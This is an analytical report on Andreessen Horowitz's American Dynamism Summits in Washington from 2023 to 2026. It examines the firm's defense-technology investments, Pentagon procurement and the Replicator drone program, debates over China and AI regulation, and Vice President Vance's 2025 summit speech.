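# Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summits in Washington, 2023 to 2026

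## The firm, its defense investments and the first summit in 2023

The American Dynamism Summit is a one-day conference that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds in Washington, D.C. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm, usually called a16z, in 2009. The firm uses the term "American Dynamism" for investing in companies that it believes serve the national interest, including makers of weapons, spacecraft, energy equipment and factory machinery. At the summit, founders of such companies meet military leaders, members of Congress and executive branch officials. The firm has held four summits, the latest in March 2026.

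Attendance is by invitation. The program page for the second event, a16z's *American Dynamism Summit* (2024), describes it as "invite-only", names a16z as host and lists no sponsor, so the firm presumably pays for the day. The firm openly wants buyers among the guests. In an early version of its standing page on the event, *American Dynamism Summit*, a16z promised to "build bridges between companies, policymakers, and government buyers", and a later version referred to "builders, buyers, policymakers, and investors". Reporters gained general access only in 2026, according to Axios' *American Dynamism and its defense tech descend on D.C* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the earlier summits therefore comes from recordings and programs that the firm chose to release.

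### Why the firm needs the government as a customer

A venture capital firm buys stakes in young companies, called its portfolio companies, with money that pension funds, university endowments and wealthy individuals commit to a fund. The firm collects an annual fee, usually about 2 percent of that money. It also keeps a share of the profit, usually about a fifth, when it sells a stake after a company has gone public or found a buyer. Most companies in a fund return little, so the fund does well only if a few of them grow many times over.

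A consumer software company can find that growth among millions of customers, but a company that builds weapons in the United States has one customer that matters, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon decides whether a new weapon has a market and what the weapon must do, and sales to allied governments also need Washington's approval. A change in how the Pentagon buys can raise or lower the value of a16z's stakes even if the products stay the same.

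The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that the defense-technology companies it examined account for a relatively small fraction of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion. Moving 1 percent of that budget from older suppliers to newer ones would give the newer ones almost $10 billion a year.

### Boyle's argument

Katherine Boyle, a partner at the firm and a former Washington Post reporter, supplied the name American Dynamism and the reasoning behind it. *Building American Dynamism* (Boyle, 2022) starts from *The Decadent Society*, a book by the columnist Ross Douthat about Western decline. Boyle agreed with Douthat that American institutions had failed, citing the withdrawal from Afghanistan, but disagreed that technology had stagnated. She wrote that technology companies had remained inventive and kept growing for 25 years, and that firms such as Moderna, Amazon and Zoom had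 made up for the government's failings during the pandemic. She concluded that national renewal depends on technologists who build companies to address public problems, from national security to housing and education.

She also gave three reasons why the time was right. Investors had plenty of capital and were looking for opportunities in government markets. Young people who might once have entered public service were joining startups. And the government was changing as a customer, "albeit reluctantly", because the Pentagon had seen in the early 2010s that it could not keep up with adversaries without ties to Silicon Valley. She acknowledged that newer companies in aerospace, intelligence and defense "depend on selling to government", and that in the regulated sectors she had in mind the government is a customer, a competitor or both.

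Parts of the argument are weak. Boyle compared the roughly $1 trillion that went into American venture-backed companies over two decades with the $6 trillion spent on the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan, and attributed the different outcomes to incentives. A war and a portfolio of companies have no common measure of success, so the comparison cannot show that investors would spend defense money better. Her examples also depended more on Washington than she acknowledged. Federal money paid for much of the development of Moderna's vaccine and bought doses in advance, and NASA contracts sustained SpaceX in its early years. This history fits a partnership between government and industry better than it fits her claim that policy in Washington is not what spurs American dynamism. She came close to saying so herself: "Washington and Silicon Valley are going to have to become friends."

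David Ulevitch, also a partner, and Boyle launched the practice in *Investing in American Dynamism* (2022) on January 14, 2022, the day the essay appeared. They wrote that its sectors offered "tremendous venture-scale opportunities", which makes the essay an investment thesis as well as a view about the country. They named several companies already in the firm's portfolio: Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and surveillance systems; Shield AI, which writes software that flies military aircraft; Skydio, which makes drones; Flock Safety, which sells license-plate cameras to police; and Samsara, which puts sensors in truck fleets. Only some of these companies depend on military orders.

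The founders had their own reasons to agree. In a16z's *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, a November 2025 conversation among the partners, Horowitz recalled that he and Andreessen had worried about the technology in American weapons but "didn't have a plan" until Ulevitch proposed hiring Boyle. Andreessen recalled that Netscape, their earlier company, made its first sales call at the Pentagon in 1994 and became a major supplier. Both saw it as a low point when Google, after employees protested in 2018, withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to analyze drone footage.

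The practice has grown quickly since. By 2025 it had a dedicated fund of $600 million (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025, *From Thesis to Meme to Fund*). Its present fund exceeds $1 billion, and Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind* describes it as "America-first".

### The gap between a prototype and a program of record

The firm most wants to change procurement, the process by which the government decides what to buy, from whom and on what terms. The procurement schedule is a poor fit for startups. The Pentagon plans its spending five years ahead, and officials begin work on each year's budget about two years before the money arrives. Congress must then approve the money, usually for a stated purpose. When Congress runs late and passes a stopgap bill, the Pentagon generally cannot start new programs until the full budget passes. A company with a working drone this spring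 may wait two or three years for an order large enough to sustain it, and may run out of cash first.

Prime contractors, the large, established companies that contract directly with the Pentagon for major weapons systems, can afford the wait because they have revenue from other programs. They also have staff with security clearances, accounting systems that federal auditors already accept, and decades of dealings with the offices that write the requirements. Mergers since the 1990s have left only a handful of prime contractors. In the partners' conversation, Ulevitch blamed this consolidation for weak innovation, cost overruns and delays, and a16z mocked the contractors' "Soviet-style five-year plans" in its introduction to the recording.

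Selling the Pentagon a prototype is the easier part, because it has research money and flexible contracts for trying things out. To buy in quantity, a military service normally has to write a formal requirement and find room in its budget. The product can then become a program of record, which has its own continuing line in the defense budget and gives the supplier steady revenue. Many products never get that far, and people in the trade call the gap between prototype and program of record the "valley of death".

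Anduril won a steady government customer early. Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, founded Anduril with several partners in 2017. Rather than wait for an agency's specifications, the company used investors' money to build surveillance towers that automatically spot people and vehicles. Customs and Border Protection tried out a few near San Diego in 2018 and made the towers a program of record in 2020. But that agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, outside the Pentagon's budget process. Two older companies, SpaceX and the data-analysis company Palantir, had a harder time. According to a16z's *American Dynamism Summit 2026* (2026), they "had to fight to even be allowed to compete". SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014, and Palantir sued the Army in 2016.

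There are good reasons for the slowness. Congress ties money to stated purposes so that it can track spending, and testing protects the soldiers who will depend on a weapon. A service that adopts a new system also takes on years of training, spare parts and repairs. But concern about the slowness extends beyond investors. In December 2021, before Boyle's essay appeared, Congress created a commission to rethink the Pentagon's budgeting. The war in Ukraine then gave critics an example. In *How the U.S. Can Rewire the Pentagon for a New Era*, Smith and Ulevitch (2023) pointed to comparatively cheap drones, precision artillery that used networks such as SpaceX's Starlink, and the rise of "attritable" equipment, which is cheap enough to lose in numbers. Weapons that change within months are hard to buy through a budget that fixes purchases years in advance.

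### The first summit

On February 6, 2023, a16z began publishing recordings of its first summit, and Ulevitch (2023) recommended them the next day. Their descriptions place the event in Washington but don't include the date or venue. *Disrupting the World’s Largest Asset Class with Adam Neumann* (Andreessen, Ulevitch and Neumann, 2023) presents "never-before shared footage" as Neumann's response to the talk that followed a16z's investment in his company "back in August", so the conversation probably took place between August 2022 and early February 2023. The first summit is dated to 2023 because the recordings were published that year, but the event may have taken place in late 2022.

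The program covered housing as well as defense. Neumann, the co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, discussed his new housing company, Flow, with Andreessen and Ulevitch, partners at the firm that had just financed it. In a16z's *Easing the Housing Crisis by Building Better Tools* (2023), Boyle interviewed Adena Hefets, who ran the rent-to-own company Divvy Homes. They discussed, among other things, how government investment and "even regulation" could help new housing companies, a more favorable view of Washington than the one in Boyle's essay.

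The session closest to government was a panel, a16z's *Autonomy & Defense Policy in the 21st Century* (2023). The speakers were Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer and a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The author Jacob Helberg moderated. They discussed American drone policy, the shape of a modern military, and the balance between public and private investment in autonomous weapons and ownership of them. According to the firm's description, "there's no doubt that autonomous weapons systems are the future". With that wording, the firm treated the military's reliance on such weapons as settled but left open how the military should buy them, a question in which Anduril had a direct commercial interest, as did a16z as its shareholder.

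Luckey gave a keynote, which Ulevitch singled out for praise. It is probably the talk that the firm released as a podcast a month later, a16z's *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy with Palmer Luckey* (2023), since the episode notes link to the summit's page. The title borrows Franklin Roosevelt's 1940 phrase for American industry as the supplier of the Allies. In its summary, the firm begins in the 1960s, when technology companies with Pentagon funding created the processors that would later launch satellites and guide missiles. On this account, Silicon Valley began as a defense supplier, and Luckey was asking it to return to that work. The firm adds that today's companies can and must move faster still, because adversaries are "scal[ing] up their aggressions".

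a16z had also invested in weapons manufacturing well before it released the summit recordings. In March 2022 the firm published *Investing in Hadrian*, which explained its stake in a company that builds automated factories for precision parts. Hadrian's founder, Chris Power, had come to the United States a few years earlier to work on advanced manufacturing, and he described the underlying problem in an interview with Boyle, a16z's *Rockets, Jets, and Chips*. He said that makers of rockets, satellites, jets and drones outsource 80 to 90 percent of their custom parts, and that this $40 or $50 billion of spending goes to some 3,000 small shops, most of them run by their owners. Power's company sells a solution to this problem, but if his figures are right, a military that needed many more missiles quickly would soon run short of machinists, whichever company had designed the missiles.

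Gallagher is the only serving official known from the summit recordings to have attended. The firm was able to put a legislator with influence over defense on stage beside an executive whose company it partly owned. His presence is not evidence that the summit influenced him, because he was already a prominent critic of China. In January 2023 he became chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The published descriptions mention no promise of a contract or a bill.

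### A crowded calendar

Helberg, the moderator of the Gallagher panel, started the Hill and Valley Forum with other technology investors at about the same time. The newsletter Newcomer names his co-hosts as Delian Asparouhov, of the venture firm Founders Fund, and Christian Garrett, of 137 Ventures, and describes a meeting of "China hawks and defense boosters". The forum has a more official setting than a16z's summit. The NonZero Newsletter reported on one edition in a 450-seat theater in the Capitol Visitor Center, with more than 40 panelists, ten of them members of Congress. No single firm owns the forum, but its message on China and weapons is much the same as the summit's. Founders Fund is also an early investor in Anduril.

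This overlap makes it hard to credit any later change in policy to one event. A member of Congress who came to support faster procurement in 2023 could have heard the case at either gathering, from the firm's lobbyists, or in the news from Ukraine. Campaign money is another channel of influence, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that defense-technology contractors working on AI have given generously to elected officials. The partners were also making their arguments in Washington before the first summit. Horowitz and Boyle had presented them to ITIF, a think tank there, by April 2022 (*Investing in American Dynamism*, 2022). In *How to Win the Fight for America*, a speech to another Washington defense conference, Boyle (2023) recalled warning about the Pentagon's "laborious, unproductive procurement process" two years earlier, during the Reagan National Defense Forum.

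## The January 2024 summit: Pentagon buying, China and AI regulation

The second summit took place on January 30, 2024, at the Waldorf Astoria on Pennsylvania Avenue. a16z's published agenda lists a welcome from Boyle and Ulevitch followed by 13 sessions, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. An evening reception followed at the National Portrait Gallery.

| Start | On stage | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
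| 10:30 | Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense | Sharon Weinberger, The Wall Street Journal |
| 11:00 | Brian Schimpf, chief executive of Anduril | Morgan Brennan, CNBC |
| 11:20 | Emilie Choi, president of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | Ben Horowitz, a16z |
| 11:45 | Wes Moore, governor of Maryland | Ben Horowitz, a16z |
| 1:00 | Mark Cuban, Cost Plus Drugs, an online pharmacy | David Ulevitch, a16z |
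| 1:30 | Ed Park and Todd Park, Devoted Health, an insurer | Vijay Pande, a16z |
| 1:50 | Jan Sramek, California Forever, a planned new city | Katherine Boyle, a16z |
| 2:10 | Christopher Wray, director of the FBI | David Ulevitch, a16z |
| 3:00 | Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jake Auchincloss | Katherine Boyle, a16z |
| 3:30 | Martin Casado, a16z, on the future of AI | none |
| 3:40 | Senator Todd Young | Martin Casado, a16z |
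| 4:10 | Senator Bill Cassidy, with Vijay Pande | Will Shrank, a16z |
| 4:40 | Marc Andreessen | Tyler Cowen, George Mason University |

Public officials appeared in six sessions. Hicks served in the Biden administration, Moore and Auchincloss are Democrats, and Gallagher, Young and Cassidy are Republicans. The firm's people moderated five of the six. Weinberger, the only outsider to interview an official, asked Hicks how she would know if her program had fallen short. Casado more often stated the firm's view and asked Young whether he shared it.

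Most of the business speakers came from companies backed by the firm or its co-founder. Anduril, Coinbase and Devoted Health were portfolio companies, and Andreessen had invested his own money in California Forever. Cuban, who financed his pharmacy himself, was the exception. Some of these companies had urgent business with the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission was suing Coinbase when Choi spoke with Horowitz, an investor in her company, in a talk titled "Regulating Crypto in the Name of National Competitiveness".

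The order of the program also put buyers next to sellers. Schimpf followed Hicks, and in the transcript from a16z (2024) Brennan opened by noting that the deputy secretary had just been on stage. The firm also made podcasts at the summit. Doug Beck, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, is one of ten speakers in an episode by Huff, Beck and colleagues (2024), *What is American Dynamism?* In another, according to a16z, Boyle spoke with Beck and Schimpf together. Wray's session was more general. The agenda listed a talk with Ulevitch about AI, espionage and the FBI's work with private companies.

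### Hicks and Replicator

Hicks, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, had announced Replicator in August 2023. She aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in several domains such as air and sea, to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The initiative had clear appeal for a16z's defense companies because it addressed the gap between building a prototype and getting a large order.

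*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman 2026), an insiders' history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, explains how Replicator worked. The initiative created no new office. The military services proposed systems they were already developing, regional commanders said which ones they needed, and Beck's unit followed up on the paperwork. The Pentagon normally confirms a need before picking a product, which can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials did both at once, and sometimes used a single secure call to decide matters that would otherwise have gone from office to office in a memo. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, about three months after the first planning meeting.

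On stage, Hicks gave Weinberger two measures of success, according to a16z's *Collaborative Disruption at the DoD with Kathleen Hicks and Sharon Weinberger* (2024). The first was delivering thousands of systems on time. The second, which she called the "real payoff", was a Pentagon that bought everything faster. Only the first has a figure and a deadline, so it is the only one the program could clearly fail to meet.

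Weinberger then raised with Hicks the investors' complaint that orders had not kept up with the about $100 billion of venture capital that had gone into defense since 2021. Hicks answered that the Pentagon had plenty of procurement money and that the issue was what it bought. She wouldn't guess how many prime contractors there should be. She agreed that the buying system needed fundamental reform but made no commitments, saying Congress would allow more freedom only after the Pentagon had shown good results with the powers it already had.

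She announced that the Pentagon would send Congress a spending plan for Replicator within days, according to Defense Daily's *DoD To Submit Replicator Spending Plan To Congress In Coming Days* (2024). Congress would learn which systems she had chosen, and the public might learn later.

She had made those first choices the month before the summit, so they can't have resulted from it. Companies could also reach her without the summit. In December 2023 she held private meetings with technology executives in California, and some of them complained anonymously to Politico about Replicator. Anduril's Chris Brose, a speaker at the first summit, publicly told the complainers to "lend a hand".

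### What Replicator delivered

The Pentagon was well short of its goal when the deadline passed in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who put deliveries at that point in the hundreds. The official appears to be T.S. Allen, who had directed the program's first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes Allen as saying thousands more were on contract when he left that summer. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified. Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025 believing the program was on track, write that they cannot say whether it met the goal on time.

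Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon has named few of the suppliers. It has confirmed four aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service:

- AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it
- Anduril's Altius-600
- Anduril's Ghost-X
- Performance Drone Works' C-100

Press reports also list an Anduril undersea vehicle, the Dive-LD, and Fortem Technologies' DroneHunter F700. Anduril made half of the confirmed aircraft, but that is weak evidence of its share of the money, because more than 30 companies won awards and most of their names remain secret. Three-quarters of the winners were not traditional defense contractors, which is the kind of result a16z had been asking for.

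The program fell short partly because of the products. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, reported that some systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity, and that some "existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many different drones together. DroneXL (2025), citing the same investigation, adds that several systems failed repeatedly in tests. The Pentagon hurried to buy and some of the products weren't ready, which complicates investors' usual account that slow government buying holds back good products.

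Hicks and Sherman blame Congress for another part. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late, and for 2025 it passed only a full-year stopgap. They have an obvious interest in that explanation, but the dates support it.

The record is better on the second measure, faster buying in general. Congress put $16 billion into drones, cheap munitions, military AI and similar technology in July 2025, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that $4 billion to $8 billion of it goes to more of the kinds of systems that Replicator bought. The Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times that it had moved Replicator to a new group under Special Operations Command.

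Later deliveries have been larger, but they were mostly defenses against drones. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports on shipments during 2026, for about $782 million, to the command responsible for the Middle East. They included more than 24,000 counter-drone items, some 1,300 attack drones and just over 100 sea vessels. A different Pentagon office made these deliveries, although the task force that fielded the defenses had taken over the money for Replicator's second phase, which dealt with enemy drones.

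Anduril has meanwhile become much more than a supplier. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a project to identify the technologies that the military will need in future wars. Its co-directors are Anduril founder Palmer Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Luckey now helps advise the military on which weapons it needs while his company sells weapons, a role that gives Anduril more influence than any summit panel could.

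### Two congressmen on separating from China

Gallagher returned for a second year, now as chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and shared the stage with Auchincloss, a Democrat on the same committee. Both are former Marines. They disagreed more than the speakers in any other session with a surviving transcript. *The China Threat* (Boyle, 2024) reproduces their exchange in full.

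Gallagher wanted to separate the American and Chinese economies much further. He wanted to bar American money, public and private, from more sectors of Chinese technology because he believed billions of dollars were reaching companies that build weapons for use against Americans. He also wanted to close the licensing exemptions that still gave Huawei access to American technology and end China's permanent normal trade status. He wanted closer trade with allies instead, starting with Britain.

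Auchincloss opposed the change in trade status and was wary of long lists of protected industries. He said advanced semiconductors belonged on such a list, but he had yet to hear a convincing case for anything else. He feared that the policy would become an excuse for lobbying, with every industry coming to Congress and telling lawmakers "how strategic they are". He said this at a conference whose host invests in companies on the ground that they serve the national interest. He thought that about 90 percent of the questions that matter in the contest concern America itself, including its schools, research spending and infrastructure, and he cited falling math scores among 15-year-olds.

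They agreed that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, should be forced to sell the American business. Gallagher had argued for this in print before the summit, and he introduced a bill to force a sale five weeks after it. President Biden signed a version of the bill in April.

They also agreed about the Pentagon, where their views were closest to the firm's commercial interest. Auchincloss said the country needed the Pentagon to be a "good, reliable, expeditious customer" rather than an investor, and told Boyle that her portfolio would not reach its potential without one. Gallagher wanted the Pentagon to make big bets on a few companies outside the prime contractors, and Congress to tolerate some of those bets failing.

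Gallagher had some influence over Replicator. He had chaired a House hearing on it in October 2023, where he warned the Pentagon against paying for it with money meant for long-range missiles, and Hicks later assured him that it would not. He generally favored new suppliers but questioned a program that would buy from them. He left Congress in April 2024 and later joined Palantir to run its defense business.

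### The China argument against regulating AI

Three sessions late in the day were largely about AI. Casado gave a ten-minute talk, and the conversations with Young and Andreessen followed. The agenda called Young's conversation "Why America Must Lead in AI Investment, Not Regulation", but a16z dropped "Not Regulation" from the title when it published the transcript. Young had helped run the Senate's AI Insight Forums, nine closed roundtables with outside experts, and Casado had attended one. Young said his colleagues had come away believing that Congress must regulate AI, but lightly (Casado (2024), in *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*).

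Neither Young nor Andreessen set out the whole argument from China, but their two conversations contain its parts. The country that leads in AI will gain great economic and military advantages. The United States leads now, and China is its only comparable rival. In a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen credited China with a big home market, a huge number of researchers and strong state support. American rules on building AI slow down American companies but not Chinese ones, so the delay reduces the country's lead. Young added that if Americans want privacy and consumer protection built into future AI, they should be the ones to design it.

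The speakers instead wanted to regulate how AI is used. Andreessen compared AI to microchips and databases, which the government doesn't regulate as such. A drug that AI designs already needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, so on this view existing law is enough. Young likewise preferred laws that prohibit harmful conduct without naming a technology, though he allowed for exceptions. He also wanted more federal research money, and he and Casado praised the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put $53 billion into semiconductors and authorized research spending in fields including AI.

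Andreessen objected on similar grounds to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. He thought its directives were fairly benign and said the best thing about it was that it wasn't an open attempt to kill AI. But he complained that it invited some 15 agencies to claim authority over AI in undefined ways, which he said would mean a long period of confusion.

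He also defended open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, as a matter of national security. He argued that companies that hide their code leave the flaws in it, and that a spy could steal it by paying a cleaner to plug in a USB stick. Published code, he said, gets more scrutiny and ends up safer. He named Mistral, a French developer, as an example of success but did not mention that a16z had led its funding round the month before.

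People who cite China as a reason not to regulate AI are right that regulation can hold developers back and that rivalry makes this more serious, but how much it does so depends on the rule. Fifteen agencies with overlapping claims could slow a company badly, while a duty to report test results, which falls on a handful of developers that spend enormous sums on each model, would hardly change who is ahead. China has also had binding rules for its own generative AI developers since August 2023, though they mostly concern political content.

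Rivalry with China can also be a reason for more rules. If AI is decisive for national power, the government has good reason to make developers guard it, and Andreessen's story about the cleaner supports doing so. Publishing a model also gives it to Chinese engineers. His comparison with ordinary software is weak here, because nobody can yet inspect a model's billions of numerical settings for flaws as a programmer reads code, and a developer can't recall a model after release. Gallagher had just spent half an hour on the same stage calling for tighter controls on technology and capital because of China.

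Regulating how AI is used also leaves a gap. The drug example works because a company must get approval before it sells a drug, but someone who uses a model to break into a power grid asks for no approval, so the authorities can act only afterwards. Andreessen answered that AI will also strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and drones. That may well be true over time, but it doesn't guarantee that the defenses will be ready before the attacks.

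When Casado asked how likely an AI catastrophe was, Young called the probability low "but not non-existent". He said the country should hedge against such risks, starting with serious study before any costly restrictions. Casado then asked whether humanity faced more risk with AI or without it. Young expected some "unsteadiness" in the short run, while people worked out countermeasures, and lower risk in the long run. He said he wasn't pandering.

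He also said that Congress would soon be writing and voting on AI bills, and that some members had only a superficial idea of the technology. He urged the founders and investors in the audience to visit those members and correct their understanding. This is the clearest case in the 2024 transcripts of an official inviting the firm's guests to influence legislation.

### Federal AI policy since the summit

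The federal government moved toward the firm's position a year later. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Andreessen and Horowitz had by then backed Trump's campaign, a more direct route to influence than a conference held under his predecessor. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to revoke Biden's order, and many other companies and conservatives wanted it revoked.

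In June 2026, however, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but like Biden's reporting rule, it singles out the most capable models regardless of their use, which Andreessen had argued the government should not do.

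## The March 2025 summit: Vice President Vance's speech and the firm's allies in government

a16z held its third summit on March 18, 2025, two months into the second Trump administration, and returned to the Waldorf Astoria. Vice President JD Vance gave the opening speech. The White House streamed it and brought a press pool, so the public has a fuller record of the speech than of anything else at the first three summits. Andrews (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of March 18, 2025*, described white flowers at nearly every seat and red, white and blue lighting around the ballroom. The New Yorker writer Emma Green reported that the audience included members of Congress, founders, investors and Defense Department officials. Andreessen was at home with the flu. The audience stood and applauded as Vance walked onstage to "Forty Hour Week", a country song that thanks steelworkers and other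 laborers.

Vance once worked for the investor Peter Thiel's venture firm, and Andreessen helped raise the money when Vance started his own in 2020, according to Bay News 9 (2025). When Vance's office announced the speech, Axios (2025) judged that the technology industry's influence on federal policy now equaled or exceeded Wall Street's.

Vance said that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department leases federal land for drilling and mining, had been at the summit earlier and would return. Kelly Loeffler, who runs the Small Business Administration, sat in the front row.

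Some other sessions dealt more directly with selling to the military. Alex Miller, chief technology officer for the Army's chief of staff, and Justin Fanelli, his counterpart at the Navy, spoke with the a16z partner Leila Hay about how startups can work with the Pentagon. According to the firm's summary of *How to Build with the Department of Defense* (Miller, Fanelli and Hay, 2025), they thought the real bottlenecks were cultural rather than technical. The firm itself usually describes the budget calendar and the rules as the main obstacle.

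A second panel, a16z's *The Dual-Use Founder*, featured three military veterans who had started companies: John Doyle of Cape, a mobile carrier; David Tuttle of Rune, which makes military logistics software; and Grant Jordan of SkySafe, which tracks drones. a16z had invested in all three companies, and one of its staff moderated. They discussed what the war in Ukraine had changed, and whether a veteran should found a company right away or first work at a company like Palantir or Anduril.

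Ulevitch had described the firm's main worry before the event in an Axios interview titled *David Ulevitch*. He expected future wars to depend on large numbers of cheap weapons, and he thought people discussed the supply chain problem too little. He said the United States could not fight with robots if China refused to ship the batteries and motors. Vance based his speech on a similar concern about lost factories, though his argument started from workers and wages.

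### Vance's argument

Vance used his summit speech to try to settle a dispute within Trump's coalition. A month earlier, at a conference in Paris, he had urged governments to embrace AI, and a journalist had written that the speech exposed a tension between "techno-optimists" and the "populist right". In Vance (2025), *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, he calls himself a proud member of both tribes and says the conflict between them is based on a mistake.

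Vance started with work, saying that in a healthy economy technology "enhances, rather than supplants, the value of labor". People in the 1970s feared that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work. Vance said the machines instead made tellers more productive, and that the financial sector now employs more people in customer service than it did then, in more interesting, better-paid jobs.

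He then conceded a good deal to the populists, saying that workers had watched factories leave and that their leaders had assumed welfare could replace a job. He recalled a Silicon Valley dinner in about 2016 where he said he worried that people who lost their jobs would lose their sense of purpose, and a chief executive told him that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would replace it.

Vance blamed the trouble on two errors made during 40 years of globalization. The first was leaders' assumption that rich countries could keep designing products while poorer countries made them. Designers and manufacturers share patents, methods and sometimes employees, he said, so the countries with the factories also learned to design. The second error was relying on cheap labor, which he called a "crutch" and then a drug. He argued that a company has less reason to invent if it can cut its costs by moving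 to a low-wage country or hiring low-wage immigrants.

If he was right, workers and technologists had been harmed by the same policies and should support the same remedies. He named four:

- tariffs, to protect American industries and wages
- a crackdown on illegal immigration, to keep employers from substituting cheap labor for better methods
- cheaper energy, partly to power AI
- tax cuts, including immediate deductions for equipment, research and factory construction

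Vance used shipbuilding as his main example of what a country loses when it loses its factories. During the Second World War, the United States built three cargo ships every two days. It now builds about five commercial ships a year, 0.1 percent of the world total, while China builds more than all other countries combined. Vance said that a rival like that would obviously use AI to advance its own interests, so the United States had to be "tech-forward" too.

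Shipbuilding is an awkward example for Vance's remedy. Since 1920 the Jones Act has reserved cargo between American ports for American-built ships, so American shipyards have long faced no foreign competition in that market. They still build very few ships, at several times the foreign price. South Korea and Japan, where wages are high, build most of the ships that China doesn't. Cheap foreign labor therefore explains only part of the American industry's decline, and industries protected from competition can also stop innovating.

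Vance also didn't explain how innovation that is good for the economy would help a particular worker. He noted that a higher minimum wage is said to push McDonald's to install ordering kiosks, and he approved of companies innovating when they can't get cheap labor. But a kiosk does a cashier's work, so the cashier benefits only by finding a better job elsewhere, which the populists doubted would happen.

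### Cash machines and cheap labor

The cash machine story is true up to about 2010. The economist James Bessen found that the machines cut the number of tellers in a typical city branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40 percent more of them in cities. The economist David Autor counted roughly 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010. Tellers also spent more of their time advising customers and selling products. Total employment grew much faster, so tellers still became a smaller share of the workforce.

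The trend then reversed as customers began to bank by phone and banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell to about 350,000 by 2023. Vance avoided this decline by counting everyone in financial customer service, a much broader group. Tellers earn more in nominal terms than in the 1970s, as nearly all workers do, but their median pay in 2024 was under $40,000, well below the overall median. Cash machines took over only one of a teller's tasks, but phones made branch visits unnecessary, so Vance's example is reassuring about AI only if AI turns out to be more like the cash machine.

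His claim about cheap labor has some support. The economist Ethan Lewis found that in the 1980s and 1990s, American factories in cities that received more low-skilled immigrants installed less automated machinery. The end of the bracero program, which had brought in hundreds of thousands of Mexican farmworkers, provided a sharper test. Lewis, Michael Clemens and Hannah Postel found that after the government ended the program at the close of 1964, growers turned to machines where suitable ones existed, as Vance would predict. But the wages of American farmworkers, whom the policy was meant to help, rose no faster than before.

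Vance also said that productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that imported large amounts of cheap labor, from Canada to Britain, and that the connection was "very direct". The timing doesn't fit well in Britain, where immigration was already high in the early 2000s, when productivity was growing by about 2 percent a year, and growth collapsed with the financial crisis of 2008. Canada is a better example, since productivity fell there during the immigration surge after the pandemic, although economists also blame weak business investment. Japan admitted few immigrants for decades and still had slow productivity growth. In the United States, productivity grew by more than 2 percent in 2024, with immigration near a record high. Cheap labor may well discourage some kinds of investment, but these examples are weak evidence that it explains national stagnation.

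### How the speech was received

Reporters mostly treated the speech as an attempt to hold a coalition together. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* identified the two camps with Elon Musk and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, but included no response from either man. Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025) concentrated on AI and jobs and repeated the cash machine comparison without checking it. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Vance calls for the end of addiction to ‘cheap labor’* made the sharpest economic point, which was that giving up low-wage labor would probably raise consumer prices, at least for a time, and that Vance had not said so.

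The founders liked the speech but had reservations. In *JD Vance has a message for Silicon Valley* (Mathews, 2025), Joe Cohen, whose electric vehicle company a16z backs, said it was inspiring to hear a vice president who could talk intelligently about technology. But he also wanted tax credits, cheap loans or subsidies for manufacturing in America, so that he would have "a carrot" as well as the "stick" of tariffs. Young hardware companies often import parts, so tariffs can raise their costs long before protecting their sales.

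In his remedies, Vance also avoided skilled immigration, the issue the two camps had fought over most recently. In December 2024 populists had attacked Trump's choice of Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at a16z, as a White House adviser on AI, because Krishnan favored more skilled immigration. Musk and other technology executives defended the H-1B visa, which lets companies hire foreign engineers. At the summit Vance spoke instead about illegal immigration and cheap labor, where an audience of engineers and investors had less at stake. Six months later Trump gave the populists a clear win by imposing a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad.

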